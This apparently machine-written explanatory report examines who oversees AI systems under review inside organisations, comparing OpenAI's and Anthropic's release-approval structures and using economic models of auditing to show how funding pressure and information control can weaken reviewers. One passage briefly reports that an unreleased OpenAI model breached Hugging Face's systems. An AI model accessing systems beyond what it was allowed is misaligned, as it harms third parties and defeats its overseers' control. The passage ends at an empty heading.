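# Who oversees an AI system under review inside an organisation, and how funding pressure can override them

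## What makes a reviewer of an AI system independent?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually appoint people to check them. A bank employs model validators, who test a credit-scoring model before loan officers rely on it. A company that trains large language models has a safety team and perhaps a board committee, and may bring in an outside evaluator to run its own tests. All of these are reviewers, meaning people or bodies whose job is to check an AI system they did not build and do not directly profit from. Most work for, or are invited by, an organisation that wants the system to go ahead.

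A reviewer's independence is a matter of degree. It depends on factors such as who approves the reviewer's budget, who can dismiss the head of the review team and who reads the report first. A company can give a reviewer the written right to halt a release while someone else actually controls the decision.

### Three stages of review

An AI system is under review whenever someone tests, audits or monitors it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Developers that sign it agree to explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and how they decided to proceed. According to the code's text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they also commit to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and to lighter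 tests along the way, at trigger points such as a set amount of training compute or a new group of users.

Review can also take place during internal use, before any customer has the model. A company's own staff may use it to write code or to help test the next model. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of the EU's AI Act, includes supply for an organisation's own use in "putting into service". But its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, the Act applies least to internal use, although signatories of the code promise to assess risk throughout a model's life.

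After deployment, reviewers watch what the system does in the world. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a fresh report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), American banks were to re-examine each model at least once a year. A bad result at this stage may take away something that customers already pay for, whereas one before release delays a product.

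It also matters whether a reviewer works for the organisation that builds the AI system (the developer) or for one that uses it in its own work (a deployer). The AI Act calls a developer a "provider", a term that also covers a firm that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. A bank that writes its own fraud model is both developer and deployer, while a bank that buys one is only a deployer, and its validators may have to work with incomplete information. US regulators acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that a vendor may not hand over the code, data or methods that the bank would have had for its own model. A developer's reviewers can in principle see all of that, but they work for the company that earns money from selling the system.

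### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe who checks whom inside a large organisation. Its best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association that issued the current text in 2020 and updated it in 2024. The "lines" are roles, and one team can hold more than one. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out who would fill each role at an AI company.

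| Line | What it does | Who would hold it at an AI company, according to Schuett | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Builds and runs the system, and owns its risk | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer | Senior management, and through it the board |
| Second | Advises the first line on risk, monitors it and challenges it | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer at the top | The chief executive, and also the board's risk committee |
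| Third | Internal audit: checks whether the other two lines do their work properly | A head of internal audit, with staff who specialise in AI | The board, usually through its audit committee |

The IIA says the people who build the system remain responsible for its risk, even though risk managers help and challenge them. It also says risk managers are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line (the person or body they answer to, who sets their budget, pay and tenure). Only internal audit has independence from management as a defining feature. Some regulators try to have risk managers report at a higher level. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook (*SYSC 21*, 2024) makes a firm's chief risk officer accountable to the governing body, with a second reporting line to a senior executive for day-to-day purposes.

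Safety teams don't fit neatly into this scheme. Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, even though they seem to belong in the second line. He thought that companies should arguably avoid giving them that role. A safety team could then do a lot of testing without anyone having decided whom it is accountable to, or for what.

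When Schuett wrote, he found no public sign that either the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the model. The European Commission has since included a very similar model in its code. Under this model, a board committee oversees risk, an executive such as the head of research is responsible for managing it, and internal audit provides assurance. A chief risk officer or similar executive monitors the process and must not also run research or product development. A signatory that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, can presume that it has met the code's measure on responsibilities.

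The Three Lines Model is popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. But he found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions. The model is useful for showing who answers to whom, but its adoption is not evidence that the checking works.

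### What a reviewer can do, and what lets it go on doing it

A reviewer may have the power to see the evidence, report findings or stop the system. Organisations often grant one of these powers without the others. For example, an outside evaluator might have access to a model for two weeks but no say over its release, while a compliance officer might have a formal veto but learn about the system from a slide deck. Reporting can be a stronger power than it sounds, depending on who receives the report and whether anyone can edit it first.

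Internal audit can see almost everything and can report to the board, but it is designed not to stop anything. The IIA has auditors stay out of management decisions to protect their independence, and holding back a release looks very much like such a decision. An auditor who made it would later have to audit her own judgement. When a head of audit temporarily takes on another job, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require an independent third party to check that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. The power to stop a system therefore tends to sit inside management, close to the people with a reason not to use it, while the reviewer most separate from management can only report concerns.

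To keep these powers, a reviewer needs money to do the work, some security against dismissal, and a reporting line to someone other than the people under examination. Under the same IIA standards, the board approves the audit budget and authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit, who reports directly to the board and meets it without management present at least once a year. The IIA considers quarterly meetings the leading practice. The board only gives "input" to senior management on the head of audit's appraisal and remuneration, so executives who cannot dismiss the head of audit may still influence her bonus.

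The budget for reviewing an AI system includes computing power. A reviewer without enough of it to run a large model thousands of times cannot test the model properly, even if her charter allows it. The European Commission lists computing resources, along with staff, money and access to information, as things a signatory's management must allocate.

### Funding pressure, direct and indirect

Funding pressure is influence on a review through money, and it can be direct or indirect. Direct pressure affects the reviewer's own budget, contract or pay. The IIA lists situations that may impair an auditor's independence, including a budget too small for the team to do what its charter requires, restricted access to data, and pressure to suppress or change findings. Interference through the budget is the hardest of these to prove, because nobody has to mention the unwelcome report and there is always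 some other explanation for the cut. A team that loses two posts in the next budget round will test fewer things.

Indirect pressure arises when revenue, savings targets or deadlines depend on the result of the review. Even if the reviewer's own salary is safe, whoever decides what to do with the finding is under pressure, and the reviewer feels it as urgency. American bank regulators openly allow for this. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies wrote in April 2026 that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but that "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use the model first. Sound practice is then to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The exception is sensible, since a bank facing a wave of fraud may be better off with a half-tested detector than with none. But if the head of the business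 line decides which needs are urgent, the person facing the deadline also decides whether the model can be used before it is validated.

That guidance is not strong protection in any case. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) as too new. The Federal Reserve's 2011 version had a test for both forms of pressure: validators should generally have no stake in whether a model turns out to be valid. The test is demanding, because a validator who owns shares in the company has such a stake even if nobody touches her budget.

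### One team under two reporting lines

A hypothetical company that sells software to hospitals is about to launch a system that sorts referral letters into urgent and routine. The contract is worth £12 million a year. A week before the launch, the company's five validators find that the system marks 4% of urgent letters as routine when they are scans of handwriting. The engineers need six weeks to fix the fault. Six weeks of the contract is worth about £1.4 million, which is more than the £900,000 the validators together cost in a year.

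Suppose first that the team belongs to the head of product, who approves its budget, writes its leader's appraisal and has a bonus that depends on the launch date. The team's leader takes the finding to the head of product because she has nowhere else to take it. The launch can then go ahead without anyone lying. The head of product asks for the error rate across all urgent letters, since that is what the hospital will experience. One letter in five is handwritten and the system sorts typed letters correctly, so the rate drops from 4% to 0.8%, although just as many urgent letters are missorted as before. The release notes list the fault as a known limitation, and the chief executive is accurately told that validation is complete. The team's leader could write to the chief executive, but in three months the head of product will decide whether she keeps five posts or three.

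If the same five people reported to the board's audit committee, the committee would approve their budget and appoint their leader. The head of product could make the same case for the 0.8% figure, and might win, but could not punish the team through its budget. The committee's chair would have the 4% figure on the day the team found it, so the directors could not later claim that they did not know. If the committee had given the team the power to stop a release, the system would not launch until the committee lifted the hold. Otherwise, an executive would still decide, with the team's written objection on file.

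The new reporting line removes most of the direct pressure, but the £1.4 million is still at stake and directors care about revenue too, so the indirect pressure moves up to the boardroom. A committee that meets four times a year also needs a way to meet within a week. Reporting to the audit committee does not make the validators internal auditors, so if they help decide on releases, somebody else has to audit them.

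### The cost of distance

The move could also make the team worse at its job. Validators who sit next to the engineers hear in passing about problems with the scanner. Validators who report to a committee may have to request the data, which they can do only if they know it exists. Schuett collects several versions of this complaint from the literature on banks and other companies: risk managers lack the expertise to challenge the people they monitor, or do not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them, and internal auditors arrive too late. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, credits the three lines model with many benefits in its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) but also blames it for "siloed knowledge".

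The IIA and the Federal Reserve disagree somewhat about how much separation matters. The IIA holds that internal audit provides assurance with the highest degree of objectivity and confidence because it is independent from management. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the risk function sits. The IIA represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in the question, and neither side offers data. The agencies are surely right that a reviewer who does not understand the system will miss its faults under any reporting line. But the five validators under the head of product did find the fault, so rigour alone would not have helped them.

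In a workable compromise, the Federal Reserve accepted in 2011 that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation work, provided an independent party critically reviews that work and adds its own tests. This keeps the developers' knowledge in the review, but it requires a second team skilled enough to challenge them.

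## Who can stop a model at the leading AI companies?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a safety framework that sets out which model risks require which safeguards and who decides. Executives at both companies decide whether to release a model, but the companies differ in who can overrule them. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can halt a release directly. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects a majority of the directors and can stop a model only through them.

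### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's rules for releasing a model are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the revision, sets out two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

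OpenAI's staff first test the model against performance levels they set in advance. The internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk far enough. It can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated stand-in approves or rejects the recommendation, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

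The advisory group can see the evidence and report on it, but it cannot stop a release. Its members work for the company, and the chief executive can reject their advice. OpenAI calls them "OpenAI leaders" in the framework and "internal safety leaders" in the announcement. The framework's broader term could include leaders who also run products and have deadlines to meet.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved". OpenAI does not name the approver there, but refers readers to an appendix of the older framework. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the advisory group and on outside experts "as available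 and appropriate", so it can apparently go ahead without any outside view.

People who can change the rules can also bypass a reviewer. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for changing the newer framework. Safety staff and executives can propose changes, and the company presents the material ones "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The procedure does not expressly give the committee a vote, although the committee might claim one under its other powers.

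On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the older framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It is not clear whether OpenAI has finished the rewrite. On 19 November Stokel-Walker still described the 2025 chain of decision as in force, so the roles had probably not changed by then.

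### The committee that can halt a release

The committee's powers are firmer because OpenAI has put them in an agreement with California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation kept control and holds 26% of the equity. The attorney general agreed not to object to the change, subject to conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed.

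Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without that clause, the committee would have to wait for staff to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, and any dispute about the test results would also call into question the committee's right to act. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, called this a "pretty active role" in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

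The memorandum also requires the company's directors and the committee to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) count 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and consider this rule the most important. It addresses funding pressure more directly than anything else in either company's arrangements. But a director who believes that revenue pays for safe AI can vote for a launch and sincerely say that she was thinking of the mission, and an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

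The committee has good access to information, with one weakness. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever the board receives on AI safety. His right to information therefore depends on what management sends to the board. If the advisory group recommended a delay, the chief executive rejected the advice and nobody told the directors, this right alone would not ensure that Kolter learned of the recommendation.

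Resources are less of a worry. The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, a power that reviewers rarely have in budget disputes with the organisations they review.

### Two boards with many of the same members

The foundation's board appoints and can remove every director of the company, but many of its members also sit on the company's board. If the committee halted a release and executives resisted, the committee would need the backing of the foundation's board, and several of that board's members would also have to explain the lost revenue as directors of the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

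Both states tried to reduce the overlap. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to have at least two directors, including the chair, who are not on the company's board. Kolter is one, and the foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026. Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so the two appear to meet the Delaware condition. But California's terms require "at least one current" foundation director besides the chair, and Christiano joined almost a year after the signing, so on a strict reading he might not count.

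Two directors can raise an objection, but they cannot win a vote on a larger board by themselves. OpenAI agreed to give directors who sit on both boards annual training on their duty to the mission. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

Even a director with no seat at the company has a financial interest to consider, because the foundation owns a quarter of the business. A halt that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of the foundation's assets. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore this, but the foundation still holds its stake.

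The attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. His office can also meet senior company staff every quarter. But as Aprill pointed out, OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself, so it is hard for the public to tell how often the committee has demanded a change.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

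On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the board. Four days later Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

People still argue about what happened in those days. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. On that finding, the episode tested whether directors with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive could make the dismissal last, not whether safety reviewers could stop a model. The dismissal didn't last because the company depended on staff who could leave and investors who could withhold money, and neither group answered to the directors.

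The implications for a halted release are less clear. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees may not threaten to resign over a two-month delay. The committee now has an explicit right to halt a release, backed by an attorney general, which is more specific than anything the board relied on in 2023. But if an executive ignored a halt, the foundation's last resort inside the organisation would be to replace the company's directors so that the new directors could replace the executive, which is close to the power that failed in 2023.

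### Who signs off at Anthropic

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework of this kind. In the first version, the company promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to look after the policy and to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It has since dropped the promise to pause.

The policy now centres on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* describes the approval process under version 3.0. Internal reviewers gave feedback, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer gave final approval. The company then shared the approved report and the feedback with the board and the trust. This account is second-hand and comes from a minor news site, and Anthropic has revised the policy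 several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. If the account still holds, the board and the trust see the reviewers' objections and not just a summary, which is a strength, but they seem to see them only after the executives have approved the report.

Version 3.2, which Anthropic issued on 29 April 2026, expanded the trust's role. The trust can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the company's choice of outside reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. These powers let the trust see evidence and have someone competent examine it, but they don't let the trust hold back a model.

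### What the trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. A single "Class T" share lets the trust appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. In the prospectus for its flotation, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that the trust should help it balance its responsibilities and that the share otherwise carries no general vote and no right to profits.

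The trust therefore cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It can act only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and those directors are a majority only if the trust fills all four of its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong dated 7 October 2026, listed three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one vacant trust seat. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so the trust's directors would have lost a three-to-three vote on restraining him. The author expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again before the flotation, so the tie-break may have gone. But the prospectus gives the trust a majority of the *authorised* seats, so the trust's directors could still lack a majority of the votes if one of their seats is empty.

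The trustees may not be able to judge a dangerous model themselves. In late October they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, and it makes the right to call in outside reviewers more valuable than it looks, because a trustee who can't assess a cyberattack test can ask for someone who can.

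The trustees are also only partly independent of Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so no executive decides whether they stay, but Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### What the founders' votes control

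Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and outsiders now own part of the company without much say in it. The founders' power comes from another single share, "Class F", held by a company that the seven co-founders own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, but no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company cannot dilute this voting power by issuing new shares, and that a founder who gave away 98% of his stock would keep his say over the share. It lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

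The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority of the founders directs the vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Otherwise, the public's "Class A" shares can't decide anything, since together they never carry more than 49.9% of the votes.

The holders of the 50.1% choose who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control, and they decide shareholder proposals. They don't vote on whether to release a model, because companies don't put such decisions to shareholders, so their majority affects safety indirectly. It prevents investors who want a faster launch from voting out the directors who delay it, and it also prevents worried investors from forcing a delay. The outcome stays with the founders and the trust's directors. The founders include the chief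 executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board.

Reuters, in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, found another sign of how close Anthropic's executives are to their overseers. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so its nominating committee doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The members of the board's safety and risk committee in late October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both.

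On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders will hold "Class E" shares, which vote only on limited matters. Anthropic's staff would still have a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten a walkout in 2023 to reverse their board's decision.

Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so neither can outvote the founders, but this does not protect the company from financial pressure as their customer. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage". A long halt to a major model would cut Anthropic's income while those bills continued.

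### Where the prospectus leaves the release decision

The prospectus sets out in great detail who elects whom, but Stokel-Walker could not readily tell from it who would decide whether to release a powerful and potentially dangerous system. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board. The directors could presumably stop a release, since a board can normally instruct its chief executive, but nothing in the arrangement Frazier describes requires the executives to ask the board first.

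Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's in what they may consider. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has no published equivalent of OpenAI's rule against considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. When balancing these interests, its directors may favour either safety or profit without breaching their duty.

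That permission still has some value. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test only when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

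### The same objection at both companies

Suppose that safety staff at each company want to hold back a model for two months, and that the chief executive disagrees.

If OpenAI's advisory group recommends a delay and Altman rejects it, the Safety and Security Committee can order a halt immediately, provided it learns of his decision. The committee doesn't have to show that the model crossed a threshold or get a vote from the company's board.

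At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust reads the staff's objections. The trust can ask for an outside review, which takes time, and it can try to persuade the directors it elected. Those directors can instruct the chief executive if they have enough votes. If they refuse, the trust can replace them and try again, but by then the model may have been on sale for weeks.

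The four trustees of Anthropic's trust own no stake in the company, and none of them sits on its board. OpenAI's foundation has more power over a release, but it owns 26% of the company and shares many directors with it. Internal audit involves the same trade-off between independence and power.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers who comment on the Risk Report |
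| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated stand-in | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (second-hand account of version 3.0) |
| Who can overrule | Safety and Security Committee, directly | The board; the trust only by electing or removing directors |
| Who appoints the overseers | The foundation's board, which also appoints the company's directors | Trustees elect their successors; the trust elects four directors and the founders' votes decide the other three |
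| Who pays | The company employs the advisory group and must supply the foundation's resources free of charge; the memorandum does not set the committee members' pay | The company employs the reviewers; trustees have no financial stake, but that does not settle who sets their fees |
| What overseers may weigh on safety | Only the mission | Stockholders' interests, people affected and the public purpose |

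### Google, Meta and xAI

GovAI counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one. These frameworks are largely voluntary, so their strength depends on who could hold the executives to them. At these three companies, that depends partly on who owns the parent company.

The Straits Times contrasted Anthropic's seven founders with SpaceX, which owns xAI and whose recent flotation concentrated power in Elon Musk. If Musk wanted a model released, shareholders would be unlikely to stop him. At Meta, activist shareholders raised another safety issue, the protection of children, at annual meetings, and the company resisted them for years. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, but the pressure that led to the payment did not come from a shareholder vote.

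OpenAI has promised to let a committee halt its models, and California's attorney general can take the company to court over that promise. By contrast, when Google went public in 2004, it promised "Don't Be Evil" by putting the motto in its prospectus, but ABC News pointed out that the words were not legally binding.

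## How can control of money defeat formal authority?

A committee with the right to halt a release can use that right only if it learns that something is wrong. Finding out takes staff, computing power and time, and someone else usually pays for them.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this problem. It calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". A superior can lose real authority while keeping formal authority, because it makes sense for her to defer to a subordinate who knows much more than she does.

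### A committee that has to take management's word

The model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who investigates possible projects and recommends one. At first neither knows which projects are good. In a release decision, the committee is the principal and management is the agent. The projects are the company's options, such as releasing the AI system now or adding safeguards first.

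| Symbol | Meaning | In a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| B | The principal's gain from her preferred project | What the committee gains from the option it would choose if it knew everything |
| b | The agent's private benefit from his preferred project | The bonuses, status and career prospects that managers get from the option they want |
| α | The share of B that the principal can expect if the agent gets his way | How well management's choice serves the committee's aims |
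| β | The share of b that the agent can expect if the principal gets her way | How well the committee's choice serves management |
| E | The probability that the principal learns the facts herself | Depends on the committee's staff, computing power and time |
| e | The probability that the agent learns the facts | Usually high, since management runs the tests |

If the committee learns the facts, it picks the option it likes best. If only management knows them, the committee approves what management proposes. The committee's expected payoff is therefore

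EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of finding out. Management has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. The uninformed committee approves because α is above zero: management's proposals are good for it on average, and a blind choice could turn out much worse.

Suppose that management always knows the facts about its own AI system, and that the committee's staff discover them independently with probability 0.6. Management's account then goes unchallenged 40% of the time. If a budget cut lowers the staff's probability to 0.3, the account goes unchallenged 70% of the time, even though the committee's charter is unchanged. If a fully informed committee would halt one release in ten, the share of all releases wrongly approved rises from 4% to 7%. The minutes would look much the same, with a presentation from management followed by an approval.

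Management can also make the committee's inquiries more expensive by withholding information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from volunteering information that lowers his superior's cost of investigating only if β is greater than e. Here β measures how closely their interests match, and e is the probability that the subordinate knows the facts. Managers who nearly always know the facts therefore do better by keeping quiet unless their interests almost match the committee's.

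Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in a superior's loss of control, because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects. In their model, it is always best to give a superior somewhat more subordinates than she can properly watch. This benefit probably matters less in safety review. They contrast their model with monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. Testing an AI model against thresholds set beforehand looks more like monitoring, although faults that nobody foresaw don't fit that description.

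Even an uninformed committee can sometimes use its authority. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one of the possible projects would harm the principal. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that rules that project out. A committee could likewise block every release by default until management showed that it was safe. A budget cut would then delay releases instead of letting them through, so management would have a reason to oppose the cut. But someone would still have to check the evidence, which may require the computing power that the cut removed.

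Outsiders cannot easily tell who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect her to reject. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee never halts a model, it may be powerless, or so powerful that nobody brings it a model it would halt.

### The price of an adverse report

A reviewer who has found a fault still has to report it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*, argued that an auditor's future income from a client gives it a reason not to report faults. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, summarise the argument. An auditor gets to know a client's business in the first year, so later audits cost less. Competing firms expect this and bid below cost for the first year,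 which is called low-balling. The winner makes up the loss through later fees that exceed its costs. For example, it might charge $0.6 million for a first audit that costs $1 million, then earn a surplus of $0.1 million in each of the next four years. If the client leaves after one year, the auditor never recovers the $0.4 million. The client can therefore pressure the auditor by threatening to leave.

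Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. The argument can hold without one, because any reviewer who expects to make money from a client next year has that money to lose.

Suppose an outside evaluator finds a fault in an AI company's system, and its continuing contract with the company is worth $2 million. The company is 90% likely to renew the contract after a clean report and 50% likely after an adverse one, so reporting the fault costs the evaluator an expected 40% of $2 million, or $0.8 million. If it conceals the fault, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing $5 million, an expected loss of $0.5 million. The evaluator can therefore expect to be $0.3 million better off by concealing the fault. It need not think of itself as corrupt, since it may only have to describe a borderline result as acceptable.

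The result changes if the client no longer controls renewal. If a regulator or a pooled fund chose the evaluator and ignored the verdict, renewal would be equally likely after either report. Candour would cost nothing, while concealment would still have an expected cost of $0.5 million. Changing who signs the contract is not enough if management still influences the decision. If the company's board took over but listened to management, the gap between the two renewal rates might only shrink from 40 percentage points to 30. Candour would then cost $0.6 million, still more than concealment. With these figures, candour is the cheaper choice only if the gap is below 25 points.

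DeAngelo also described an opposing incentive. An auditor that covers up for one client may lose its other clients if they find out, so a large firm has more to lose than a small one. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) likewise treats the spread of fee income over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing. In the example, suppose the evaluator would lose every other client, each worth $2 million, instead of paying the $5 million penalty. A 10% chance of discovery then means an expected loss of $0.2 million for each other client. An evaluator with three other clients still gains from silence on average, but one with ten should expect to lose more than it gains.

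This protection is weak in AI. An in-house safety team has only one client, its employer. An evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models has few potential clients among developers, some much bigger than the rest.

In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. This definition links her work to Aghion and Tirole's. If a reviewer discovers 60% of serious faults and reports 90% of those, 54% come to light. A budget cut that halves the discovery rate or a threat that halves the reporting rate would reduce this to 27%.

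### Side deals and rewards for bad news

DeAngelo's auditor gives in to a client who might leave. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) adds a supervisor between the principal and the agent, and studies what happens when the supervisor and the agent make a deal. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence that the agent would like to hide. She can suppress it but cannot forge it. The agent may offer her money, a favour or help with her career in return for her silence.

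The principal can remedy this by paying the supervisor at least as much for revealing the evidence as the agent would pay her to bury it. If a head of product stands to earn a $300,000 bonus from an on-time launch, he could offer a reviewer favours worth up to that amount, and the board might have to match them. Few boards would want to pay $300,000 for each adverse finding. The scheme also relies on reviewers being unable to forge evidence. Many judgements about AI risk are hard to verify, so large rewards might produce false alarms.

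The reviewer can also accept a payment not to investigate in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. AI tests that need weeks of work and a lot of computing power are expensive, so a deal to skip them may be a bigger danger than a deal to lie about the results.

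Tirole's remedy also requires a principal who wants the truth. A board that wants the launch as much as management does has no reason to reward bad news. In *La collusion dans les firmes*, Vafaï (2015) considered collusion between the principal and the supervisor as well, and concluded that a firm does best to deter every form of collusion. But the people at the top would have to act on that advice, and they may themselves collude.

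### Dependence without a deal

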